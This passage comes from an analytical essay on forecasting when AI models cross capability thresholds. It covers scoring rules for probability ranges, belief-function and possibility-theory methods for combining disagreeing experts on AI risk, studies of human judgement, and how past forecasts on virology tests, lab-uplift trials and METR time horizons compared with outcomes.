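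More elaborate penalties fail too. Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), extended the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities and proved that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for them. They could get honest ranges only with a lexicographic score, which has several parts and uses the later ones to break ties. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler used a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce must give up either his view that accuracy is what makes credences rational or his view that credences should be imprecise.

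*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a related result. Under its definition, a score is proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. A completely ignorant forecaster's set includes the distributions that make a crossing certain and those that rule it out. The report "0% to 100%" must therefore get the best available score whether or not there is a crossing. But then every forecaster can get the best score by reporting "0% to 100%". For honesty to be no worse for them, their honest forecasts must score exactly as well, so every forecast short of certainty gets the same score and the score can't measure forecast quality.

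### Scores that involve the user of the forecast

The recent work avoids these results by scoring a forecast according to how it will be used. Fröhlich and Williamson set the forecaster's penalty equal to the loss of a cautious person who acts on the forecast. In the safeguards decision, a cautious developer buys safeguards and loses 8 whether the forecast is "0% to 40%", "10% to 40%" or "40%", so all three forecasts get the same score. More generally, Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any table of losses, some sets of probabilities do no better than one well-chosen distribution.

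They find that the whole set is useful when the forecaster does not know who will act on it. For any rival forecast, there is some table of losses under which the correct set does better. For example, a firm might lose 100 if it prepares for a crossing that never comes, but be able to avoid this loss by paying 70. It pays if the forecast probability of a crossing is "10% to 40%", because the upper probability of no crossing is then 90%, but not if the forecast is "40%", which puts that probability at 60%. A published forecast about a capability threshold has many users with different stakes, which is a good reason to publish both ends of the range.

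Fröhlich and Williamson also define calibration for ranges, by analogy with insurance. A forecaster is calibrated if the highest expected loss they announce would be a fair premium for covering the user's losses, neither too low nor too high in the long run. Good scores and good calibration go together for single probabilities, but the set of probabilities with the best score may be badly calibrated. A developer therefore has to decide whether it wants forecasts that lead to good decisions or forecasts whose stated uncertainty it can trust. Because the theory concerns long sequences of forecasts, a developer can't tell whether a premium was fair from the first time a model crosses a single threshold.

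Singh and colleagues elicit honest ranges by having the user act on a randomly weighted average of the distributions in the reported set. The forecaster receives a share of the user's gains and knows the odds with which the user will draw the weights, but learns the actual weights only after reporting. If the user may put all the weight on the lower end, all on the upper end, or anything in between, then misreporting either end lowers the forecaster's expected payoff, so the score is strictly proper.

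The proof depends on two conditions that are hard to meet for a capability threshold. The user's decision must be fine-grained enough to distinguish one probability from another, but a choice between buying safeguards and waiting shows only whether a probability is above 8%. The forecaster must also judge their own possible payments by the user's weights. A forecaster who believes "10% to 40%" but judges every payment by its worst case would report 40% for both ends under Brier payments.

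For models that already exist, a regulator can learn what companies know without asking for their beliefs. In a scheme by Singh and colleagues (2026), each company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on later test results. The regulator designs the licences so that a company can expect a profit if its model meets the standard, but cannot expect to recover the fee if its model fails. A company's decision to enter or stay out then reveals what it knows about its model. The method relies on test results, so it can help determine whether a model has crossed a threshold but not when the first one will.

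## Combining experts who disagree about AI risk

A developer or regulator usually consults several experts, whose opinions on AI risk can differ widely. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests describing each opinion by its Belief and Plausibility, the two measures that come from belief functions. The brief covers AI catastrophes, not capability thresholds, but both lack a record of past cases.

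### The half-seen die

Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three answers to the question of whether the next roll will be a star:

- The Belief is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star.
- The Plausibility is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones could have a star.
- The probability might be 1/3, because one in three of the sides seen so far has a star.

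Lohn writes an opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers sum to 1. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I.

### Two groups 250 times apart

Lohn applies this to a study in which people concerned about AI risk debated with skeptics. The brief gives the probability of an existential catastrophe as 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports 20% and 0.12%, which differ by a factor of about 170.

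A probability of 0.25 for catastrophe can stand for very different opinions. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] describes an expert who knows everything relevant and finds catastrophe fairly implausible. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] describes an expert who knows almost nothing, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997. The expert could also mean "I am 25% certain, and beyond that I don't know", which is [0.25, 0, 0.75].

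The two groups could even have the same Belief:

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

On these figures, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but not the case against it. Lohn doubts that this happened. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have driven others extinct, and the skeptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the two groups' Beliefs probably differed too.

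The fifth column of the table uses Lohn's formula, p = C/(C + N), to turn each triplet into a probability. The formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence we have. That may be reasonable for a die, but for AI it means that [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gets a probability of 0.25 based on 0.4% of the evidence. Dividing the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, as in the last column, gives 0.499 instead. In a footnote, Lohn likens ignorance to a uniform prior of 0.5, which would also give about 0.5 here.

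The formula has worse problems when there is no evidence against catastrophe. An expert at [0.2, 0, 0.8] assigns 0.2 to catastrophe and 0.8 to ignorance, yet the formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0), which is 1. Complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], gives 0/0, which is undefined. Dividing ignorance evenly instead shrinks the 250-fold gap in the table to a factor of two, so the gap depends heavily on the formula. Analysts who want a probability as well as a triplet would do better to ask the expert for both.

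### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn next imagines one expert who is 15% confident of catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. To combine their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining weights represent ignorance, the experts' triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The weight on neither expert's evidence establishing a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1.

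If they are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the weights gives 0.03 for catastrophe on both sides and 0.68 for no catastrophe on both sides. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight is on catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe. The two best-known rules treat it differently:

- Dempster's rule, from the statistician Arthur Dempster, discards the conflict and scales up the rest. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.
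- Yager's rule, from the computer scientist Ron Yager, turns the conflict into ignorance. Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of the weight to ignorance. The experts' weights then become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each pair of weights and rescales the results to sum to 1.

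| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty against, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

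The experts' two numbers are the same in every row. With more experts, the choice of row matters even more. Suppose ten independent experts all say 15%. Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, if each expert's remaining 85% is treated as ignorance, but about 0.00000003 if it is treated as belief that the event won't happen.

Yager's rule, applied to all ten experts' opinions at once, gives a Belief of almost zero and a Plausibility of 0.80, even though the experts agree completely. Even two identical opinions of [0.15, 0.85, 0] produce a conflict of 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) calls this auto-conflict. The "conflict" computed in these rules is therefore a poor guide to how much experts disagree.

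Lohn notes that the 0.042 from Dempster's rule is also the answer from Bayes' theorem. This is true if both experts started at 50% and separate evidence brought them down to 15% and 20%. But suppose both started at 1% and separate evidence *raised* them to 15% and 20%. Multiplying the two experts' odds and dividing by the starting odds gives

(0.15/0.85) × (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.4,

which is a probability of about 81%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started cannot tell whether their combined evidence points to 4% or 81%.

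### Objections from Zadeh and Pearl

Discarding conflict is sometimes right, as in Lohn's courtroom example. Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable, so the jury can drop that possibility and its weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The possibility that only Mrs. Peacock is reliable has a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and dividing this by the remaining 0.4 gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt.

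Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give bad results when sources conflict almost completely. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) retells his example of two doctors. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. They overlap only on the tumor, with a combined weight of 0.0001, which Dempster's rule scales up to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumor, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the tumor at 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance.

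*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), an abstract written in the 1980s, proposes a test for whether two sources can be combined. Each source labels every member of an imaginary population, and the sources pass if they could do this without giving anyone contradictory labels. If one source labels two-thirds of people "yes" and the other labels two-thirds "no", some people must get both labels, so the sources fail the test.

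On a yes/no question, sources pass this test exactly when their ranges from Belief to Plausibility overlap. Lohn's experts fail if the rest of each expert's weight goes to "no", because their ranges then shrink to two different numbers, 0.15 and 0.2. They pass if each is treated as only 30% reliable, because their ranges are then 0.045 to 0.745 and 0.06 to 0.76. The test is disputed. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, interprets the weights as conditional probabilities and argues that Dempster's rule then applies even to sources that fail the test.

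In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl objects that Belief measures the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, whereas people making decisions usually want the probability that the claim is true. For example, an engineer replacing parts in a circuit wants to know which part is probably faulty, even if another explanation is still possible.

Pearl uses a puzzle about three prisoners to show that acting on Belief can also be irrational. One prisoner is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is therefore between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule makes both the Belief and the Plausibility exactly 1/2, so the result doesn't reflect the uncertainty about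 how the jailer would choose.

The result would be the same if the jailer had named prisoner 3, so prisoner 1's Belief in his own guilt rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says. If he would try to escape at 1/2 but not at 1/3, asking the question would be enough to make him try. Pearl argues that a person's current belief should lie between the beliefs they would hold after each possible answer, and that people who break this principle will pay for useless information.

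Pearl does see a use for Belief as a way to record testimony. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants listeners to *raise* their probability, not to set it at 20%. In Pearl's translation, a Belief of p with no evidence against the claim multiplies the listener's odds by 1/(1 − p). The combined Belief of 0.32 in Lohn's ignorance case would multiply the odds by about 1.47, moving a policymaker who started at 1% to about 1.5%, far below the 32% a reader might infer from the Belief.

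Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as a "rich language" for describing evidence. But in the next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for turning that evidence into decisions cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them.

### What possibility theory would do

Lohn lists possibility theory as an alternative to probability but doesn't use it, so the calculations here apply its definitions to the brief's experts. On a yes/no question, a triplet fits possibility theory only if C or N is zero, because either the event or its opposite must have possibility 1. The opinion [0.2, 0, 0.8] fits, with possibility 1 for catastrophe and 0.8 for no catastrophe. The half-seen die doesn't fit, because one side counts in favor of a star and two count against it. The same is true of any expert who has evidence on both sides, which should include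 most people who have studied AI risk.

For the two experts whose remainders are ignorance, the possibility of no catastrophe is 0.85 and 0.8. There are two common ways to combine them:

- The minimum is 0.8, which makes the necessity of catastrophe 0.2.
- The product is 0.68, which makes the necessity 0.32, the same as the Belief from Dempster's rule.

The choice between the minimum and the product should depend on whether the experts share evidence. If two experts have read the same papers, the second opinion adds little, and the product counts the papers twice. If ten experts each assign a necessity of 0.15, the combined necessity is still 0.15 with the minimum but 0.80 with the product. Sentz and Ferson note that Dempster's rule also changes the result when an opinion is repeated, and that Dempster-Shafer theory assumes independent sources. AI experts read much of the same research and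 see many of the same test results, so the minimum is usually the better default, although it discards useful evidence when the experts are independent.

Probability ranges support the same choice. If 0.15 and 0.2 are lower bounds on a single probability, the ranges are [0.15, 1] and [0.2, 1], and they overlap in [0.2, 1].

### When the ranges do not overlap

Suppose one expert gives a range of [0.7, 1] for the probability of crossing a threshold and another gives [0, 0.2]. A possibility measure can represent each range, but no probability lies in both. The first expert's measure gives crossing a possibility of 1 and no crossing 0.3, while the second's gives crossing 0.2 and no crossing 1. Taking the lower value for each outcome leaves 0.2 for crossing and 0.3 for no crossing, although at least one outcome should have possibility 1. The higher of these values falls short of 1 by 0.7, which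 measures how strongly the experts conflict.

| Method | Combined range for a crossing |
|---|---|
| Overlap of the ranges | Empty |
| Union of the ranges, with the gap filled in | [0, 1] |
| Possibilistic minimum, divided by the highest degree | [0, 0.67] |
| Possibilistic minimum, using only the order | [0, 0.2] |
| Possibilistic maximum | [0, 1] |
| Dempster's rule | [0.32, 0.45] |
| Yager's rule | [0.14, 0.76] |
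| Average of the ends | [0.35, 0.6] |

Dempster's rule and the average each give a range that lies entirely in the gap between the experts' ranges, so both experts would reject every probability in it. The order-based minimum reproduces the second expert's opinion and drops the first's, so it would be a dangerous way to settle a question about safeguards.

Sentz and Ferson report that Dubois and Prade advise taking what the sources have in common if all of them are reliable, and taking the union, everything that any of them allows, if only one may be reliable. These two experts cannot both be right, so the second method applies, and both theories then give [0, 1]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a set of probabilities as a "credal committee", with each distribution as one member's opinion. The union keeps every member's opinion, but summarizing it as [0, 1] hides that no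 member believes the probability is 50%. Reporting "70% to 100%, or 0% to 20%" would be more useful.

Unions and maximums also let one completely ignorant expert cancel everyone else's information. Dubois and colleagues require a combination rule to avoid this, according to *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information* (2022). They also want rules to treat sources as reliable as long as the sources are consistent with one another. An analyst can meet both conditions by taking the overlap where there is one and the union where there is none.

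This method's result can change abruptly. The ranges [0.3, 1] and [0, 0.3] overlap only at 0.3, but changing the first to [0.31, 1] makes the combined range [0, 1]. The possibilistic minimum hardly changes, from degrees of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.69. However, it gives a conflict of 0.3 for the first pair, even though both experts accept a probability of 0.3, and rescaling gives [0, 0.43]. Ranges avoid this problem because one expert's lower bound can be combined with the other's upper bound, which is a good reason to prefer them for combining opinions on a yes/no question.

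Dubois and Prade's rule for combining belief functions assumes that when two sources conflict, at least one is right. If one expert puts weight on 2027 and another on 2028, the rule assigns the conflicting weight to "2027 or 2028", whereas Yager's rule assigns it to the set of all possible dates. The two rules are identical on a yes/no question.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

Lohn concedes that having several combination rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. Lohn also acknowledges that experts may be worse at stating Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. But they may be better at it if judging a source's reliability is easier than judging its claims, as it can be with witnesses. There have been no AI catastrophes to test this against. Lohn mainly aims to make communication clearer rather than to improve accuracy.

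The brief makes the modest recommendation that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Neither question requires a combination rule, so most of the problems with Dempster's and Yager's rules don't apply. Lohn reports that Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the study of skeptics and concerned forecasters, also called for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including Belief and Plausibility, in a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*.

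Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would keep such numbers out of policy altogether. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

- From past cases. There is no suitable class of past cases for extinction by AI.
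- From a reliable model. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of AI progress and governance.
- From personal judgement. Without past cases or a model behind it, they consider this a guess.

A good track record would not help much either, since ordinary scores barely penalize overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They see no reason to expect combining forecasts to help, because the forecasters may share biases. For example, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it.

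The essay concludes that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones, and should not restrict AI development. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions would increase it. The essay answers such worries by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a political principle, and people who think the possible harm is irreversible may reasonably place the burden elsewhere.

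Lohn's two extra questions would meet part of this objection, because experts would have to separate their evidence from their guesses, but Plausibility itself would not. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to stronger action. But Plausibility is high for any claim that nobody has evidence against, including claims that nobody has investigated. A policymaker who acts on a Plausibility of 0.997 therefore still needs a reason to act on this unknown rather than on all the others.

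The case against forecasts is weaker for capability thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular benchmarks, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams, but they thought this definition also made the forecast mean little for policy.

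## Studies of forecasters and their record on AI thresholds

Possibility measures and probability ranges are useful only if experts can supply the numbers. Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow the rules of possibility theory, and researchers have used a forecasting tournament to measure how much detail a good forecast contains. A few forecasts about AI capabilities can now be compared with what happened.

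### Do people already think in possibilities?

In *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*, Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003) reported four experiments and concluded that human judgement is closer to possibility theory than to probability. Raufaste's French thesis, *Psychologie Ergonomique de l'Optimisation des Processus Décisionnels* (2003), describes three experiments from this work in detail. Each used four experienced radiologists and real medical images.

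In the first experiment, the radiologists looked at 26 images and typed two diagnoses for each. On sliders from 0 to 100, they then rated how possible and how certain it was that a diagnosis was correct, and how possible it was that it was wrong. If they had taken "possible" to mean "probable", the possibility ratings for being right and wrong would have summed to about 100. These sums averaged 108.9, and the corresponding sums for certainty averaged 96.8. Unlike ordinary probability, both theories of non-additive measures predict departures in these directions.

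But the radiologists usually broke the rule that sets possibility theory apart, which is that an event can have some certainty only if it is fully possible. In 96 of 104 cases, they gave their preferred diagnosis a certainty above 0 and a possibility below 100. Their averages were 76.3 for certainty and 83.2 for possibility. As a probability range, that is about 76% to 83%, which a possibility measure cannot express. Raufaste acknowledges that the results also fit belief functions.

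Raufaste blamed the sliders for the failure and, at Didier Dubois's suggestion, replaced them with a single scale. A radiologist now gives either a possibility, and the scale sets the certainty to 0, or a certainty, and the scale sets the possibility to 100. Ψ is the average of the two, so a possibility of 60 gives Ψ = 30, and a certainty of 40 gives Ψ = 70. Because the scale fills in the other number, no answer can break the rule that failed in the first experiment, so the later experiments test the max and min rules but not that one.

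For "diagnosis A or diagnosis B", the second experiment did not separate the theories well. The radiologists' answers averaged 59.2 on the Ψ scale, and the max rule predicted 58.0. The probability rule also fitted after Raufaste left out the 12 cases out of 96 in which it predicted a number below 0 or above 100. In the third experiment, the max rule was off by 3.2 points on average and the probability rule by 7.8, again with impossible predictions left out. For "A and B" with independent diagnoses, the answers averaged 37.0. The min rule predicted 35.4 and multiplying the probabilities predicted 32.5, though the two correlated equally well with the answers. When one diagnosis affected the other, neither theory's rule worked.

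These differences are small and come from very few people. The statistical tests also treat about a hundred answers as independent, although the same four radiologists gave all of them. However, Raufaste points out that every participant had studied probability and none had studied possibility theory, so their education should have favoured probability.

The Ψ scores were also nearly the same on average as the probabilities the radiologists gave when asked directly. For example, someone who would say 25% gives a possibility of 50 and a certainty of 0. A Ψ score of 50 stands for total ignorance, but a person would also give it for a coin known to be fair, so the scale does not distinguish ignorance from randomness.

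Some well-known errors in judgment count against both theories. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people often judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This violates both probability theory and possibility theory, because "A and B" can never be more probable or more possible than A.

Later work tested ranking theory, which is related to possibility theory, on more people. Ranking theory gives each claim a degree of disbelief, and "A or B" gets the lower of the degrees for A and B, as with Shackle's degrees of surprise. In the first three experiments of *Behavioural and theoretical support for ranking theory as an alternative model*, with 168, 63 and 200 participants, people used these degrees consistently. The degrees followed the logarithm of the probabilities people gave, which fits the idea that degrees of possibility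 represent orders of magnitude. A reader could therefore convert the degrees back into rough probabilities, so the experiments do not show that people lack probabilities.

### What words and coarse categories lose

A forecaster who finds numbers unnatural can use words. Raufaste cites studies by Zimmer from the 1980s in which students were well calibrated when researchers represented the meaning of each verbal expression as a possibility distribution and took its middle. Ordinary readers don't have such distributions to help them interpret a writer's words.

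In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and add that nobody can tell whether an analyst's "high confidence" means something nearer 70% or 90%.

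Readers can make a similar mistake with the vocabulary of possibility theory. "A crossing in 2027 is fully possible" means only that the forecaster sees no reason to rule it out, but a policymaker could easily take it to mean "likely". A range such as "10% to 40%" is harder to misread this way, though it does not show whether the forecaster considers 25% more plausible than 10%.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when grouped into coarse categories. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, from a tournament that ran between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the forecasts into categories of equal width, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The tournament's organisers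 called the best 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters.

| Number of categories | All forecasters: average loss (median) | Superforecasters: average loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| 3 | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236% (55%) |
| 2 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (142%) |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their scores were very low to begin with. A forecast of 2% for something that does not happen scores 0.0004. With two categories, the forecast becomes 25% and scores 0.0625, which is over 150 times worse but still not a bad score.

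The loss also depends on the probability being forecast. For forecasts near 50%, using seven categories made scores only 1% to 2% worse, even for superforecasters. For forecasts below 15%, the median loss for superforecasters was 32%, while the typical score of forecasters as a whole improved by 0.5%. Many forecasts about catastrophic AI risks are well below 15%, so the value of an exact figure depends heavily on who gave it.

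Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 probability categories on average. Education and skill with numbers made little difference to how finely people could judge probabilities, but an hour's training in probability and working in a team helped.

This may not apply as well to capability thresholds. The tournament asked about events such as elections and quarterly economic growth, for which forecasters could often look up past cases. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and no question ran for several years. The tournament also asked only about future events, not about present facts such as whether a country is already pursuing nuclear weapons or whether an existing model has crossed a threshold. Friedman and colleagues expect people to judge present facts at least as finely, but they had no data to test this.

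The results give reason to be wary of purely ordinal possibility theory with only three or four words, at least for questions like the tournament's. They are not evidence against probability ranges, because every forecaster gave a single number and Friedman and colleagues imposed the categories afterwards. Nobody tested whether a person who believes "10% to 40%" does better by writing 25%.

Superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions, but researchers have also relied on them for much longer-term ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 170 people, half of them superforecasters, as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. It also notes that the superforecasters and the subject experts disagreed substantially.

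### The virology test that AI passed early

The clearest case of forecasters missing an AI threshold is in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about several AI capabilities that might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent thought AI would not do this until after 2030.

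The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team in April 2025, only months after the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Most of the individual forecasts for the virology test were too late. In its summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute reports that most participants put the virology result after 2030. A minority must have given earlier dates. Across all the capabilities, most experts thought dates between 2030 and 2040 likely.

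This spread shows how much people disagree, not how unsure each of them is, so it is still not a probability range. The institute published a distribution of *median* forecasts, and a person's median is the date they think the event is equally likely to come before or after. Someone with a median of 2032 might give 2025 a probability of 15% or of almost nothing.

Respondents were also partly wrong about how good models already were, though the question asked about timing. If a model matched the team within months of the survey, existing models were probably close already, and most respondents did not know it. Testing corrected that part of the mistake.

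The mistake mattered by the respondents' own estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. A policymaker who relied on the predicted date would have used 0.3% when the experts' answers implied 1.5%.

### The laboratory trial that disappointed forecasters

An AI model that does well on a written test may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

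Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the forecasts with the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
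| Median forecast of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The remaining 30 people were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about this kind of work and did worst, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The percentages correspond to 5 of 76 novices without AI and 4 of 77 with it. In samples this small, chance could account for some of the gap between forecast and result. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, as the median forecaster expected, a trial this size would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the gap in the group with AI. If the true rate there were 27%, four or fewer successes would occur in about one trial in a million, and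 even at the superforecasters' 16%, in only about 0.4% of trials.

The trial provides less information about uplift. The overall medians of 12% and 27% imply an uplift of a little over twofold. The trial's counts of 5 of 76 and 4 of 77 give a standard 95% interval for the uplift of about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial neither established an uplift nor ruled out a doubling. This result could reassure a developer whose threshold is a fivefold uplift more than one whose threshold is a twofold uplift.

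Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, similar to the gap between skeptics and concerned forecasters on existential catastrophe. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

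Their forecasts for future trials became very similar. For a 2026 repeat of the trial by Active Site with newer models, the median forecast for the group with AI was 7%, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%. For a 2030 repeat, it was 11%, with quartiles of 8% and 15%.

Even if the true success rate were 7%, a trial with 77 novices would give a result between 6% and 7.5% only 18% of the time, because exactly five successes is the only outcome in that range. A reader could easily mistake "6% to 7.5%" for a range that should contain the result half the time. The forecasters also agreed partly because they had seen one another's forecasts, which gave them no new information about the 2026 models.

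Forecasters' dates for the virology test were too late, and they overestimated how much AI would help novices. Moving every AI forecast to an earlier date would have improved the first forecast but made the second less accurate.

### Forecasting from a trend

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of asking experts for a date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the longest time horizon in its original data had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable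 answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a forecast of AI time horizons for the end of 2026. In January of that year, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

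By March, a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the original median and well inside the forecast range of 15 to 40 hours, though the comparison is rough because METR had since changed its tasks. Still, the March estimate was weak evidence for giving up the forecast, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

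The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. METR's January update used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest.

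These uncertainties translate into a range of dates. Suppose a developer sets a hypothetical threshold at a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Growing from 27 to 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings.

- With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model crosses the threshold about 9.5 months after November 2026, in September 2027.
- If the 27 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by 4.3 months in either direction, to April 2027 or January 2028.
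- If the doubling time goes back to seven months, the date is June 2028.

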